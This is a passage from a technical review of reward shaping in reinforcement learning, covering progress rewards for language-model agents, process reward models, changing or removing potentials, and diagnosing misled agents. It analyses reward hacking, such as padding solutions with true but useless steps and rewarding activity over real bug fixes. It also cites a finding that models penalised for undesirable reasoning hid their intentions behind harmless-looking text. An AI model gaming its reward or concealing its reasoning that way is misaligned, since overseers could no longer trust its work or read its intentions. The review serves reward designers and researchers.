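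The researchers have measured only a small benefit from progress rewards so far. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model with and without these rewards and tested both versions on 18 difficult computing and mathematics tasks, with five attempts at each.

| Training reward | Average graded score | Attempts that fully solved a task | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
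| Task reward only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Change in progress at each turn | 0.29 | 7% | 11% |
| Level of progress at each turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% |

The difference between 6% and 11% is one task out of 18. The saving in computation is clearer. Each training step took 16.7 GPU-hours with the task reward alone and 9.0 with progress rewards, because the training code discarded groups with equal rewards and drew new ones.

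The reward in the last row of the table is a bonus for being in a particular state, like the bonus for waiting near a goal. Hu and colleagues found that with this reward, more attempts reached the length limit before the model submitted its work.

Averaging can also go wrong when an agent is rewarded for progress at each turn. Suppose an attempt earns a total of 0.25, spread equally over ten turns. The reward still to come is 0.25 at the first turn and 0.025 at the last, and its average over all ten is about 0.14. If the code subtracts that average at every turn, the last turn scores −0.11 although it made as much progress as the others. Hu and colleagues avoid this by comparing each turn with the same turn of the other attempts. When they pooled the turns, the average score was 0.28 and the share of tasks solved fell back to 6%.

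### Credit for activity

Ready-made answer keys are rare, so designers often reward things that are easier to count. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account, describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs. The model worked on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from public code projects, and a fix counted as successful if the project's tests passed.

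With that reward alone, training collapsed within 30 steps. The model's choices became almost fully predictable and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Verma then added credit for the length of the output, the number of commands, the text they produced and the size of the edits. This removed the groups in which every attempt earned zero. The final version, which also had several other safeguards, ran stably for 146 steps. At the end, only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model could fix no more bugs than before.

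Verma concludes that the shaping created a signal, but one that rewarded activity instead of repair. For example, suppose every attempt in a group fails. One attempt runs three commands and finds the faulty function, but writes the wrong fix. Another runs twelve commands in unrelated files. If each command earns credit, the second attempt gets the higher score whatever the weight, and GRPO makes the model more likely to act as it did in that attempt.

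The figures support only half of this account. If the model had learned to look busy, its shaped reward should have risen, but the average was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146. The rewards for activity may already have reached their maximum by step 16, or the model may have learned very little. Verma also blames the small number of tasks and the model's limits, and no run separates the effect of shaping from these other factors.

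Together with Wang's agents and the TEV tasks, this case suggests what to check before training. In an all-fail group, where every attempt fails, the shaping term alone decides the ranking, so that ranking has to be right. A designer can test this, whatever the term's weight, by collecting a few dozen all-fail groups from the untrained model, sorting the attempts in each group by the shaping term alone, and having someone who knows the task compare the top attempt with the bottom one. If the top attempt is nearer to a solution only about half the time, the term will push the model hard in an arbitrary direction.

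### Rewards for steps of reasoning

For math problems, developers often give partial credit with a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. Yang and colleagues describe how people first labeled the training data for these models by marking every step, and how later labels came from automatic estimates of whether a step tends to lead to a right answer. They also cite evidence that the automatic labels are often worse.

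Even accurate step scores can mislead a model if the training code adds them up. On a problem that needs five steps, a correct solution might score 0.9 on each step, while a wrong one scores 0.3 on the third step, where it makes its mistake, and 0.9 on the other four. A padded version of the wrong solution adds 15 true steps that restate known facts, each scoring 0.95. Its total is 18.15, compared with 4.5 for the correct solution.

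| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 5 steps | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, 5 steps | 3.9 | 0.78 | 0.3 |
| Wrong and padded, 20 steps | 18.15 | 0.91 | 0.3 |

When the step scores are summed, the padded wrong solution scores much higher than the correct one, and adding a reward of 1 for the right answer wouldn't change that. The padded solution gains reward from true but useless statements, much as the bicycle agent gained reward by riding in circles. Averaging the scores removes the direct reward for length, but easy steps still reduce the mistake's effect on the average, and here the padded solution still scores slightly higher than the correct one.

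Making every step score negative creates the opposite problem. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 from each score, so that a good step scores −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. On a hard problem that takes 20 good steps, the step scores add up to −2. If the final answer is right 30% of the time and a right answer earns a reward of 1, the expected total is −1.7. Writing one bad step and giving up scores −0.7, which is higher. The best policy on hard problems is then to stop at once, and a model can collapse to very short answers early in training, when it is rarely right.

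Scoring a solution by its worst step avoids the padding. According to Yang and colleagues, *Stop Summation* (2025) identified summing step rewards as a main cause of this kind of reward hacking, and found that using the minimum instead reduced it substantially. The value of each step is the lowest reward from that step onward. In the wrong solution above, the first three steps get 0.3 and the last two get 0.9, and restating facts can't raise any of these values.

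Taking the minimum step score penalises two sound steps before the mistake along with the mistake itself, and one misjudged step can give a correct solution a low score. It also favours short solutions. If the scoring model wrongly marks down one step in ten, it will do so at least once in 41% of correct five-step solutions and 65% of correct ten-step solutions. A reward for the right answer has to be large enough to outweigh this bias.

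A designer can instead reward the change in an estimate of success, which makes the estimate a potential. If a partial solution has a 60% chance of ending correctly and a wrong step lowers this to 10%, the step earns −0.5. A step that restates a fact leaves the estimate unchanged and earns nothing. But if GRPO scores the attempt as a whole, only the final estimate matters once the changes are added up, and the check on the answer has usually determined that estimate already. Rewarding the changes helps only if the algorithm scores each step separately, as the TEV training did for each turn.

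Rewarding improvement doesn't remove the risk of magnification either. Wang tested a reward for gains in prediction accuracy under full group normalisation. The agents didn't collapse, but they solved only 32% of the games in the final test, while three runs without a prediction reward averaged 44%.

Rewarding a model's reasoning also affects what people can learn by reading it. Yang and colleagues warn that a model may imitate careful argument only superficially, for instance by adding logical connectives. They also cite Baker and colleagues, who found that strong penalties for undesirable reasoning led models to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking text.

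### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

When no program can check the answer, a learned reward model often supplies the reward for the whole attempt. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it scores the better of two answers higher. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are, but that gap can strongly affect how fast the language model learns.

Suppose that before training, a language model gives a good answer to each question 10% of the time and a bad one otherwise. One reward model always ranks the answers correctly, but it gives 0.51 to the good answer and 0.49 to the bad one. Another gives 1 to the good answer and 0 to the bad one, but it swaps these scores on one question in ten. Training uses the same policy-gradient updates as the earlier choice between three actions, with a learning rate of 0.1. The table shows how often the language model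 gives the good answer when trained with each reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | After 500 updates | After unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 against 0.49 | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| 1 against 0, reversed on a tenth of questions | 90% | 89% | 90% |

The perfectly accurate reward model has the right optimum, but after 500 updates the policy trained with it has learned almost nothing, because each update is 50 times smaller. The less accurate model has the wrong optimum on a tenth of the questions, yet it produces a better policy within any ordinary training budget. Wang points to a related result by Leng and colleagues (2025), in which the spread of rewards within a group sets a lower bound on the size of the policy gradient.

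The spread of scores also depends on the model being trained. A reward model may separate good essays from bad ones very well and still give nearly equal scores to everything a particular model writes, because that model's essays are all similar in quality. The designer should therefore measure the spread on groups of that model's attempts, and measure it again as the model improves.

Dividing by the group's spread removes this difference in speed. In a group with four good answers and four bad ones, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 become +1 and −1, just as scores of 1 and 0 would. This is a good argument for the division, and Wang cites a 2026 defence of it by Ge and colleagues. But if all eight answers are equally bad and the reward model's scores vary between 0.488 and 0.492 only because of noise, the division scales that noise up to the same size as a real difference. If training only subtracted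 the mean, the noise would hardly change the model, but a correct preference of 0.51 over 0.49 would hardly change it either.

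## Changing or removing the shaped reward during training

Designers often change or remove the shaping term during training, either because they have a better guess at what it should be or because they want the agent to finish training on the task reward alone. The agent keeps the value estimates, policy and stored experience it acquired under the old reward, and each of these can mislead it for a while after the change.

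### Potentials that change over time

Some researchers used to think that a potential had to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it can keep changing without changing the best policy, as long as the shaping term is

F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s)

Here Φ_old(s) is the potential that the current state had when the agent arrived there, and Φ_new(s′) is the potential of the next state when the agent arrives in that one. If the potential at step t is Φ_t, the discounted terms along a run are

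γΦ₁(s₁) − Φ₀(s₀)
+ γ²Φ₂(s₂) − γΦ₁(s₁)
+ γ³Φ₃(s₃) − γ²Φ₂(s₂)
+ …

The agent receives Φ₁(s₁) on arriving in s₁ and loses the same amount on leaving, even if the designer has changed the potential in the meantime. These terms cancel, so only the potential at the start remains, as before.

The code therefore has to store the potential it used when the agent arrived in a state. Suppose a state's potential shrinks a little with every visit. If the code adds 0.6 to the reward when the agent arrives, then looks the potential up again and subtracts 0.5 when the agent leaves, the agent gains 0.1 on each pass and can again collect reward by going in circles. Changing the potential only between episodes avoids this, because the ordinary theorem then applies to each episode separately.

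Shaping with a potential that changes during training is not equivalent to starting with a particular set of initial values. Suppose one learner receives the shaping, while another starts with the original potentials in its value table. The potential of s′ then rises from 0.4 to 0.9. With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the rise adds an extra 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045 to the first learner's update when it next moves from s to s′, but adds nothing to the second learner's. The other actions in s get nothing extra, so the two learners may rank the actions differently. For a single agent, Devlin and Kudenko expect this difference to affect exploration but not the final policy. Several agents learning together may settle on different behaviour.

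Each action's estimated value reflects the potential when the agent last tried that action. Suppose action a is worth 1 and action b is worth 0.8, both end the episode, and the potential of the state drops from 0.5 to 0. If the agent learned about a before the drop and about b after it, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.8, and the agent prefers the worse action until it tries a again. If the potential falls steadily, the actions the agent tried recently look better than those it hasn't tried lately, so it tends to repeat those recent actions, much as it does with low initial values.

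Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated their result with random potentials that never settle. This is a fairly easy test of the problem because random changes, unlike a steady drift, tend to average out across actions. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) also point out that the random potentials did not improve performance.

### Stored experience under an old potential

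Many algorithms, including DQN and SAC, store a large number of past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. When the potential changes, the implementer has to decide what shaping reward to assign to those old steps.

Suppose states A and B start with potentials of 0.5 and 0.6, the designer later doubles both, and γ is 0.9. The table gives the shaping rewards for moving between the two states.

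| Potentials in the calculation | A to B | B to A | One round trip, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old for both states | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.095 |
| New for both states | 0.08 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| New on arrival, old on departure | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The last row shows an easy bug to write. If the code stores the amount subtracted for leaving a state and recalculates only the amount added for arriving in the next one, moving in either direction gives a positive reward. Going back and forth forever is then worth 0.85/0.19, or about 4.5, more than a goal worth 1.

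Devlin and Kudenko's formula also combines an old potential with a new one, but the new potential added on arriving in a state is then subtracted on leaving it. In the buffer, the next transition still subtracts the old potential, so the terms don't cancel.

The other two rows are consistent but have drawbacks. If the code keeps the old rewards, each training batch mixes steps from several potentials, so the critic fits several reward functions at once. If it recalculates both potentials, the batch is consistent, but every value shifts whenever the potential changes, and the critic has to learn the new values. Bahrpeyma suggests changing the potential only at intervals and emptying or reweighting the buffer each time, which wastes some experience. The review found no controlled study of which choice works best.

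In a 2026 preprint, Müller and Kudenko learn a potential from the preferences of a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text) and recalculate the stored rewards whenever they update it. They claim that the optimum is unchanged, but Bahrpeyma could not confirm this, partly because their description doesn't make clear whether they recalculate one potential or both.

Removing the shaping also leaves old shaped rewards in the replay buffer. If the buffer holds a million steps and the agent adds one at a time, three quarters of the samples still include the shaping 250,000 steps after the designer turns it off. Storing the task reward and the shaping term separately lets the code drop the shaping from every stored step at once, but the rewards used to train the critic then change abruptly.

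### When the shaping stops

A critic that has learned the shaped values estimates V(s) − Φ(s), so its estimates are too low by Φ(s) once the shaping stops. This error can turn a good policy into a bad one. Suppose that in state A the agent can either take an exit worth 0.8 or go on to state B, where the next step reaches a goal worth 1. The potentials are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and γ is 0.9.

| Choice | True value | Estimate learned with shaping |
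|---|---|---|
| In A, go on to B | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| In A, take the exit | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| In B, finish | 1 | 0.2 |

The agent correctly prefers going on to B, by a margin of 0.1. Now the shaping stops. The new target for going on to B is only 0.18, which is the task reward of 0 plus 0.9 times the estimate in B. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for going on falls from 0.7 to 0.58 in three episodes. This is below the exit's 0.6, so the agent switches to the exit.

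The estimate for the exit then rises to its true value of 0.8, and the estimates on the way to the goal rarely change because the agent seldom goes there. With ε = 0.05 and two actions, the agent goes on to B by chance in about one episode in 40. It needs 29 more visits before its estimate for going on exceeds 0.8, so it takes the wrong exit for about 1,160 episodes. The potential was helpful, and the policy was already right before the designer removed the shaping.

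The general reason is visible in the error that drives learning. With the task reward and a critic of V − Φ, the error for a step is

r + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

Just after a potential is removed, the critic's error equals the correct error minus the old shaping term. Until the critic adjusts, removing the potential has the same effect as shaping with the opposite sign, so a potential that was helping the agent will briefly mislead it.

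This affects policy-gradient methods less if they rely more on actual returns. Just after the shaping stops, the one-step advantage estimate (λ = 0) is −0.52 for going on to B and +0.1 for the exit, which wrongly favours the exit. At λ = 0.95, the estimate for going on rises to +0.16, which makes it the preferred choice again.

The designer can avoid the error by adding Φ(s) to the estimates when the shaping stops. In the example, this turns 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 into the true values of 0.9, 0.8 and 1. With a neural network, the code can keep adding a fixed Φ(s) to the critic's output. It is even simpler to leave the shaping on, because a potential that keeps the right optimum does no harm at the end of training.

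Bonuses that aren't derived from a potential can make the wrong policy optimal, so the designer may have to remove them. The critic's values are then too high by the total bonus the agent expected to collect. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 per step made waiting beside the goal appear to be worth 2, while reaching the goal was worth 1. After that bonus is removed, the critic must update its estimate for each way of waiting about 690 times before reaching the goal looks better.

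### Fading the guidance out

A gradual change gives the critic time to adjust. If the designer removes a tenth of the potential at a time and lets the critic settle in between, the estimate in state B is never wrong by more than 0.08, compared with 0.8 for a sudden stop. (The gradual schedule in HuRL spreads its change over training in a similar way.)

The usual code for fading multiplies the whole shaping term by a weight w that falls from 1 to 0. Bahrpeyma points out that this loses the guarantee, and that the correct form is

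F = γw_newΦ(s′) − w_oldΦ(s)

The usual code gives the agent an extra γ(w_old − w_new)Φ(s′), which is another small bonus for being in a state with high potential. The bonus matters more when the weight changes faster. With a potential of 1 and γ = 0.99, fading the weight from 1 to 0 over 100,000 steps adds at most 0.001 to the value of staying in one place, which is harmless in most tasks. Fading it from 1 to 0 within every episode of 100 steps adds about 0.63. Changing the weight only between episodes removes the bonus.

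A fixed schedule can also remove the guidance before the agent has learned anything. *LAGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) instead ties the weight of the shaping term to the agent's progress. After each attempt by a simulated robot arm, a vision-language model describes what went wrong, and the shaping term rewards changes that bring the robot closer to the goal or to states that match this feedback. The weight falls as the robot succeeds more often.

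On ten manipulation tasks with random goals, the robot succeeded 70.4% of the time on average, compared with 49.8% for SAC with the task reward alone. In a separate test on a few tasks, removing the adaptive weight or either part of the shaping lowered performance. But the weight has a minimum above zero, so the robot never trained without guidance. The code also limits the size of each shaping reward and skips it on successful steps, so the invariance theorem does not apply to the method.

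The measure of progress can also be misleading, because it can be high even if the robot never succeeds. It is the larger of the success rate and the square of the share of steps that seem to bring the robot closer to the goal. If 90% of the steps seem to make progress, the measure is at least 0.81 whatever the success rate, and the weight falls most of the way to its minimum.

### Advice that stays out of the reward

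Harutyunyan and colleagues' flawed method for using expert advice changed its potential during training. Correcting the method restored the right policy but made good advice useless. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the corrected agent adds back the latest potential before choosing an action, but its estimates come from earlier steps, when the potential was closer to zero. When the advice is good, the latest potential is more negative than the one the agent learned with, so adding it back penalises the actions the expert recommends.

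Their own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns one set of values from the task reward and a separate set from the advice. It then chooses the action with the highest

task value + ξ × advice value

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. The advice affects which actions the agent tries, but no advice reward enters the task values. When ξ reaches 0, there is no error of size Φ(s) to correct.

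Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a 2-by-2 grid, using an expert that rewarded moves away from the goal. PIES found the best route, but the flawed method did not, even with more exploration. Good advice sped up PIES only slightly on this grid, because any agent learns such a small task in a few episodes. On the 20-by-20 grid and on cart-pole, PIES with good advice learned faster than an unguided Sarsa agent.

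The weak point is the speed of fading. They tried several values of C and kept the best, which was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice on the small grid. Suppose the right action is worth 0.9, the wrong one is worth 0.8, and bad advice adds 1 to the wrong one. With C = 5 the agent prefers the right action from episode 6, and with C = 50 only from episode 47. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose between them in advance. They didn't test bad advice on the larger tasks, where a mistake would waste more steps because an episode on the 20 by 20 grid can last 10,000 steps.

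If the advice in PIES has kept the agent away from part of the task, its value estimates there are still close to their initial values when ξ reaches 0, so it has to keep exploring after the advice is gone. A schedule that lowers ε to zero at the same time as ξ would prevent this exploration.

### The agent's own estimate as the potential

Adamczyk and colleagues do without a designer's guess by using the agent's current value estimate as the potential:

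Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a)

Here η sets the strength of the shaping. The potential changes with every update, but the code uses the same version for both states of a step, as in the second row of the replay table. A table of values provably converges if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The best action in each state stays the same, and the value of each state settles at V\*(s)/(1 + η).

For positive η, this limit is very tight: at γ = 0.99 it is about 0.005, so the potential can be at most half a percent of the estimated value. The Atari experiments used settings from 0.5 to 10, and even 0.5 would satisfy the condition only if γ were below 1/3. We can therefore conclude little about the experiments from the proof, although an algorithm can still converge when a sufficient condition fails.

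With a table and only one action in each state, the method turns out to be a change of learning rate. The error that drives learning becomes

r + (1 + η)[γV(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose the next step reaches a goal worth 1, the estimate starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first update raises the estimate to 0.1 with or without shaping. Without shaping, that is 10% of the way to the final value of 1. With shaping at η = 2, the final value is 1/3, so the same update covers 30% of the distance, as if the learning rate were three times as high. With several actions, this equivalence holds only on steps where the agent takes its preferred action. Even then, a fair comparison still needs an unshaped agent with a well-tuned learning rate.

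The method also can't guide an agent to its first reward. If every estimate starts at zero, the potential is zero everywhere until the agent finds a reward. In an untrained network, the potential is whatever the random weights produce. The benefit therefore has to come from learning faster from rewards the agent has already found.

Adamczyk and colleagues trained agents on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps, with five runs for each setting. Their strongest evidence is that a single setting for all the games, η of about 2, gave the best median score. They also report the improvement in each game with the best of the six non-zero settings. This is less convincing because, even if none of the six had any effect, the best of them would beat the true average by about 1.3 standard errors by luck.

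Stopping this kind of shaping leaves a large error in the critic. At η = 2, a converged critic's estimate for every state is a third of the true value. The designer can correct this by adding the current potential, η max Q(s, a), to every action's estimate in each state before turning the shaping off.

### Lasting effects on policies and networks

The effect of a bad bonus can persist in a policy after the bonus ends, even when the critic is accurate. Suppose a softmax policy chooses between two actions with task returns of 1 and 0.1, and the designer adds a bonus of 1.8 to the second. The second action is better by 0.9 while the bonus lasts, and the first is better by 0.9 after it ends. The policy starts with a 50% probability for each action and is trained with the exact gradient and a learning rate of 0.1.

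| Chance of the right action when the bonus stops | Updates to return to 50% |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 74 |
| 1% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | about 5,600 |

After the bonus is removed, undoing its effect takes as long as the bonus was active, because the updates retrace the same path in reverse. Recovery can be harder for an agent that learns from its own attempts, because when the right action has a probability of 0.1%, the agent tries it only about once in 1,000 attempts. Wang's collapsed language models are an extreme case, because they had no successes left to learn from.

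Neural networks may add a further problem, because an agent's early weights are the starting point for everything it learns later. Nikishin and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents can rely too heavily on their earliest experience. Lyle and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, found that networks can lose some of their ability to fit new targets during training, a problem often called loss of plasticity.

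Neither study tested reward shaping, but both give reasons to suspect that it could have lasting effects. Shaping influences which states the agent visits first, and removing it gives the critic new targets late in training, when the network may be less able to fit them. Good shaping might also give the network a better start than no shaping, because an unshaped agent in a sparse task spends its early training on experience that contains no reward.

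A direct test would compare agents that had shaping early on with agents that never had it. Behboudian and colleagues came close when they compared PIES agents, which end their training without advice, with unguided ones. But those agents used tables or simple linear functions, and the advice never entered their task values, so the results can't show what would happen with a network trained on a shaped reward.

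A designer can run the test with three agents, each given the same number of steps in the environment. The first trains on the task reward throughout. The second trains on the shaped reward and then switches to the task reward, with the critic corrected for the potential. The third does the same, but at the switch it gets a new network, trained on the stored experience with the shaping removed. The second agent should get the same number of extra updates on that experience, so that the third doesn't do better just because it trained more. If the third agent still does better than the second, the old network is probably impairing the second agent's learning. If both do worse than the first, the more likely cause is the experience they collected under the shaped reward.

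## Diagnosing a misled agent and repairing the reward

Designers often notice a problem when the shaped reward keeps rising but the agent gets no better at the task. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The shaped reward may have a wrong optimum, the agent may be on a bad learning path, or the agent may be unable to learn the task within its budget under any reward.

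The tests below start with the cheapest. The first two need only the logs and one recorded success.

### Checking the logs

The designer should log the task reward and each shaping component separately, both as written and as the learner receives them after clipping and scaling. A potential-based component can be checked by its discounted total over an episode, which must equal −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, provided the last state has a potential of zero. In the corridor, the total is −0.4 under either potential for every episode that starts in cell 2. Any other total means a bug, such as clipping, a missing γ or a nonzero potential on the last state.

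The totals must be discounted, but most training plots show plain sums. In the earlier example, the agent stands ten cells from a goal worth 1, with minus the distance as its potential and γ at 0.99. The plain sum of its shaped rewards is 29.9 if it stands still for 200 steps, but only about 11.5 if it walks to the goal. Standing still looks better on the plot, so a designer would suspect that the shaped reward has the wrong optimum, even though walking to the goal still has the higher discounted total.

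Next, the designer should evaluate the agent on the task reward alone, with exploration switched off. This takes more episodes than people tend to use. Verma mentions a comparison whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 examples to 500. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 examples and 2 with 500.

### Scoring a success under the shaped reward

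The most useful test for a wrong optimum is to record a person or a simple program solving the task, compute that run's discounted return under the shaped reward, and compare it with the misled agent's return from the same start. If the agent's return is higher, the shaped reward ranks the failure above at least this particular success. If the successful run's return is higher, the agent is missing reward it could have collected, which suggests a bad path.

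Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give an example of each in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They had language models write reward functions for small grid tasks and trained agents on them with PPO at γ = 0.99. In one task, DoorKey-8×8, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal worth 1. One reward function added 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time. This reward has a wrong optimum, because an agent that moves forward on three steps out of four collects about 1.5 by circling, while one that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 1.1.

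Another reward function for the same task gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for each step the agent held the key before opening the door. Holding the key forever is worth 1, while opening the door and reaching the goal ten steps later is worth about 1.15, so the optimal policy probably still completes the task. But an agent that has never reached the goal can only compare the 1 for holding the key with the 0.25 for opening the door, so it has good reason to leave the door shut. After a short training run, agents with this reward succeeded 29% of the time. The language model then removed the holding bonus and added a reward for getting further across the grid, and success rose to 67%.

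One recorded success can't settle every case, because a faster success might outscore the agent, or some cheat that nobody has seen might outscore both. A stronger test starts training from the success. The designer trains the agent to copy the recorded run, lets the critic learn the shaped values while the policy stays fixed, and then resumes normal training. If the agent drifts away from the task while its shaped return rises, the optimum is wrong. If it keeps solving the task, the reward can hold an agent at the goal and the trouble lies in getting there. (With group normalisation a right optimum isn't enough, since the shaping term alone ranks the attempts in an all-fail group.)

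### Comparing several training runs

The remaining tests each require a training run. The first trains an agent without shaping for the same number of environment steps. If this agent succeeds and the shaped one doesn't, the shaping caused the failure. If both fail, the result is ambiguous, and a longer run without shaping may help explain it.

Wang and colleagues found a case where the reward was fine and the agent needed more training. Their simulated hopping robot, whose ordinary reward is already dense, scored 453 after 1,000 episodes without shaping. Several rounds of reward revision raised the score to 525 but used 1,600 episodes in total. Without shaping, the robot scored 882 after 1,600 episodes.

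A short training budget can also make a task look impossible. In DoorKey-8×8, the unshaped agents of Wang and colleagues succeeded only 2.3% of the time after 3,000 episodes, or at most 1.9 million steps if episodes end after 640 steps. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, by Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), an unshaped PPO agent converged on the same task after about 2.95 million steps. The two programs differ in other ways, but the agents of Wang and colleagues may have failed mainly because their training was too short.

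The designer can then train with the shaping term halved, doubled and shifted. What to expect depends on the failure.

- Halving a flat bonus can cure a wrong optimum at once. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.2 for stepping left makes pacing the best policy, and 0.1 doesn't.
- Halving a potential does nothing for a Q-learner that has to wear down an overrated dead end, because only the ratio between the potentials in the dead end and on the way out counts.
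- Shifting does help there. Adding 1 to every potential except the last state's turns 0.8 and 0.4 into 1.8 and 1.4, which cuts the earlier figure of 690 updates per action to about 250.
- Doubling can help when a smaller reward nearby holds the agent. If that reward is worth 0.5 and the better route starts at 0.4, doubling starts the route at 0.8, so the agent tries it straight away. (The potentials beside the goal still have to stay below the goal's reward.)

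These predictions apply to tabular agents. For a policy-gradient agent, the changes affect learning only through noise and the critic's errors, so large differences between the runs suggest that the critic's errors are the cause.

A map of visited states often makes the cause obvious. The designer should draw one for each stage of training, with a count of how often the agent reached each subgoal. A short loop, or a cluster of visits beside the goal, suggests a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly. A cluster where the potential is high but every open route to the goal is long suggests a dead end. If the agent has visited everywhere on its side of the locked door but has never held the key, it probably hasn't found the task's first step.

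All of these comparisons need several seeds. Agents on a bad path often differ from one seed to the next, and a single success among the failures shows that the task can be learned. Failure on every seed is weaker evidence that it can't be. All five of Trott and colleagues' maze agents ended in the same dead end, although their reward was highest at the goal. And if 30% of seeds would succeed, all the seeds in a set of five would still fail 17% of the time, and all those in a set of ten 3% of the time.

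The number of seeds needed depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained ten agents on one reward function in DoorKey-8×8, the agents' success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Across ten different reward functions, the standard deviation was 47.5 points, so almost any seed will reveal a bad reward function in that task. In KeyCorridor, a harder task with a hidden key, about half of the variation came from neither the reward function alone nor the seed alone, so a single run is weak evidence of how good a reward function is.

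If every version fails, the designer can start episodes closer to the goal. An agent that fails from one step away has a bug or lacks information it needs. If the agent succeeds from five steps away but fails from fifty, it can complete the task but doesn't explore well enough to reach the goal from farther away.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component supplies most of the reward; the agent loops or waits | Wrong optimum | The agent's discounted shaped return beats that of a recorded success | Pay the bonus once, convert it, or remove it |
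| The discounted total of a potential-based term varies between episodes with the same start | Bug in the shaping code | Compare each total with −Φ(s₀) | Fix γ, the clipping or the last potential |
| The agent stays in one high-potential place; seeds may differ | Bad path: dead end | Training that starts from a success keeps succeeding | Correct the potential; explore more |
| The agent repeats whatever it tried first, or searches without end | Bad path: initial values don't suit the potential | A shift changes the result | Keep the shift that works |
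| Success drops just after the shaping stops | Critic still holds shaped values | Add the potential back to the critic | Leave the shaping on, or keep the correction |
| No version succeeds; the agent never reaches the first subgoal | Task out of reach or budget too small | Start near the goal; train longer | Easier starts, demonstrations, more steps |

### How designers go wrong

Most faulty rewards look reasonable to the person who wrote them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues (2023) applied eight simple checks to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in almost every one.

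Designers can also check how much risk the reward encourages. Suppose a completed trip earns 100, a crash earns -100, and staying parked earns 0. An agent that crashes on 49% of its trips then scores better on average than one that never leaves the garage. If the designer wants the agent to stay parked unless it crashes on fewer than one trip in a million, the crash penalty has to be about 100 million. Few people would choose that number by instinct, but the calculation takes only a minute. Like the check against a recorded success, it tests for a wrong optimum by comparing the rewards for two outcomes.

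Knox and colleagues also count trial and error as a warning sign in itself. Designers commonly train an agent, watch it, adjust the reward and try again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) confirmed through computational experiments that designers can overfit a reward function to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works well with those but worse with others. They then observed experts designing rewards and found the same overfitting.

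This is unsurprising given the earlier result that Müller and Kudenko's agents needed a different shift of the same potential for each set of initial values. A potential tuned in one program may therefore fail in another. Overfitting can also hide a wrong optimum. An agent trained with a weak algorithm may never discover that a bonus yields more reward than the goal, and the designer learns this only after switching to a better algorithm. A second algorithm, or at least a second set of hyperparameters, is therefore worth adding to the tests above.

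The experts also tended to judge the reward for each state and action on its own, although the agent maximises the total reward. Booth and colleagues used a small world in which an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and success is measured by the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Suppose a designer gives 1 for being fed and, as partial credit, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. Each reward looks sensible on its own, but an agent that stays beside the water averages 0.5 a step. An agent that travels between food and water, and is fed on four steps in ten and hungry but not thirsty on one more, averages only 0.45.

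Language models make similar mistakes when they write reward functions. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5's first reward functions often rewarded something on every step, as in the two DoorKey examples, or reflected a misreading of the program's interface, such as treating "turn left" as a move to the left. The misreadings disappeared when the prompt described the interface fully. Rewards that were too small were less common.

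They then trained an agent briefly on each reward function, sent the model the results and a diagnosis, and asked for a revision, up to three times. Success after full training, averaged over ten seeds, was as follows:

| Task | No shaping | First reward function | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
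| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The diagnosis itself accounts for less of the improvement than the table suggests. On KeyCorridor, revision using only the raw numbers reached 11.5%. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised this to 70.7%, and adding the specific diagnosis raised it to 86.7%, though the last increase could be due to chance. In a stricter comparison, three language models received the full interface and the list of mistakes before writing anything. Revision then gave no clear gain in any of the six pairings of model and task after Wang and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the benefit seems to come from providing the list of common mistakes in advance.

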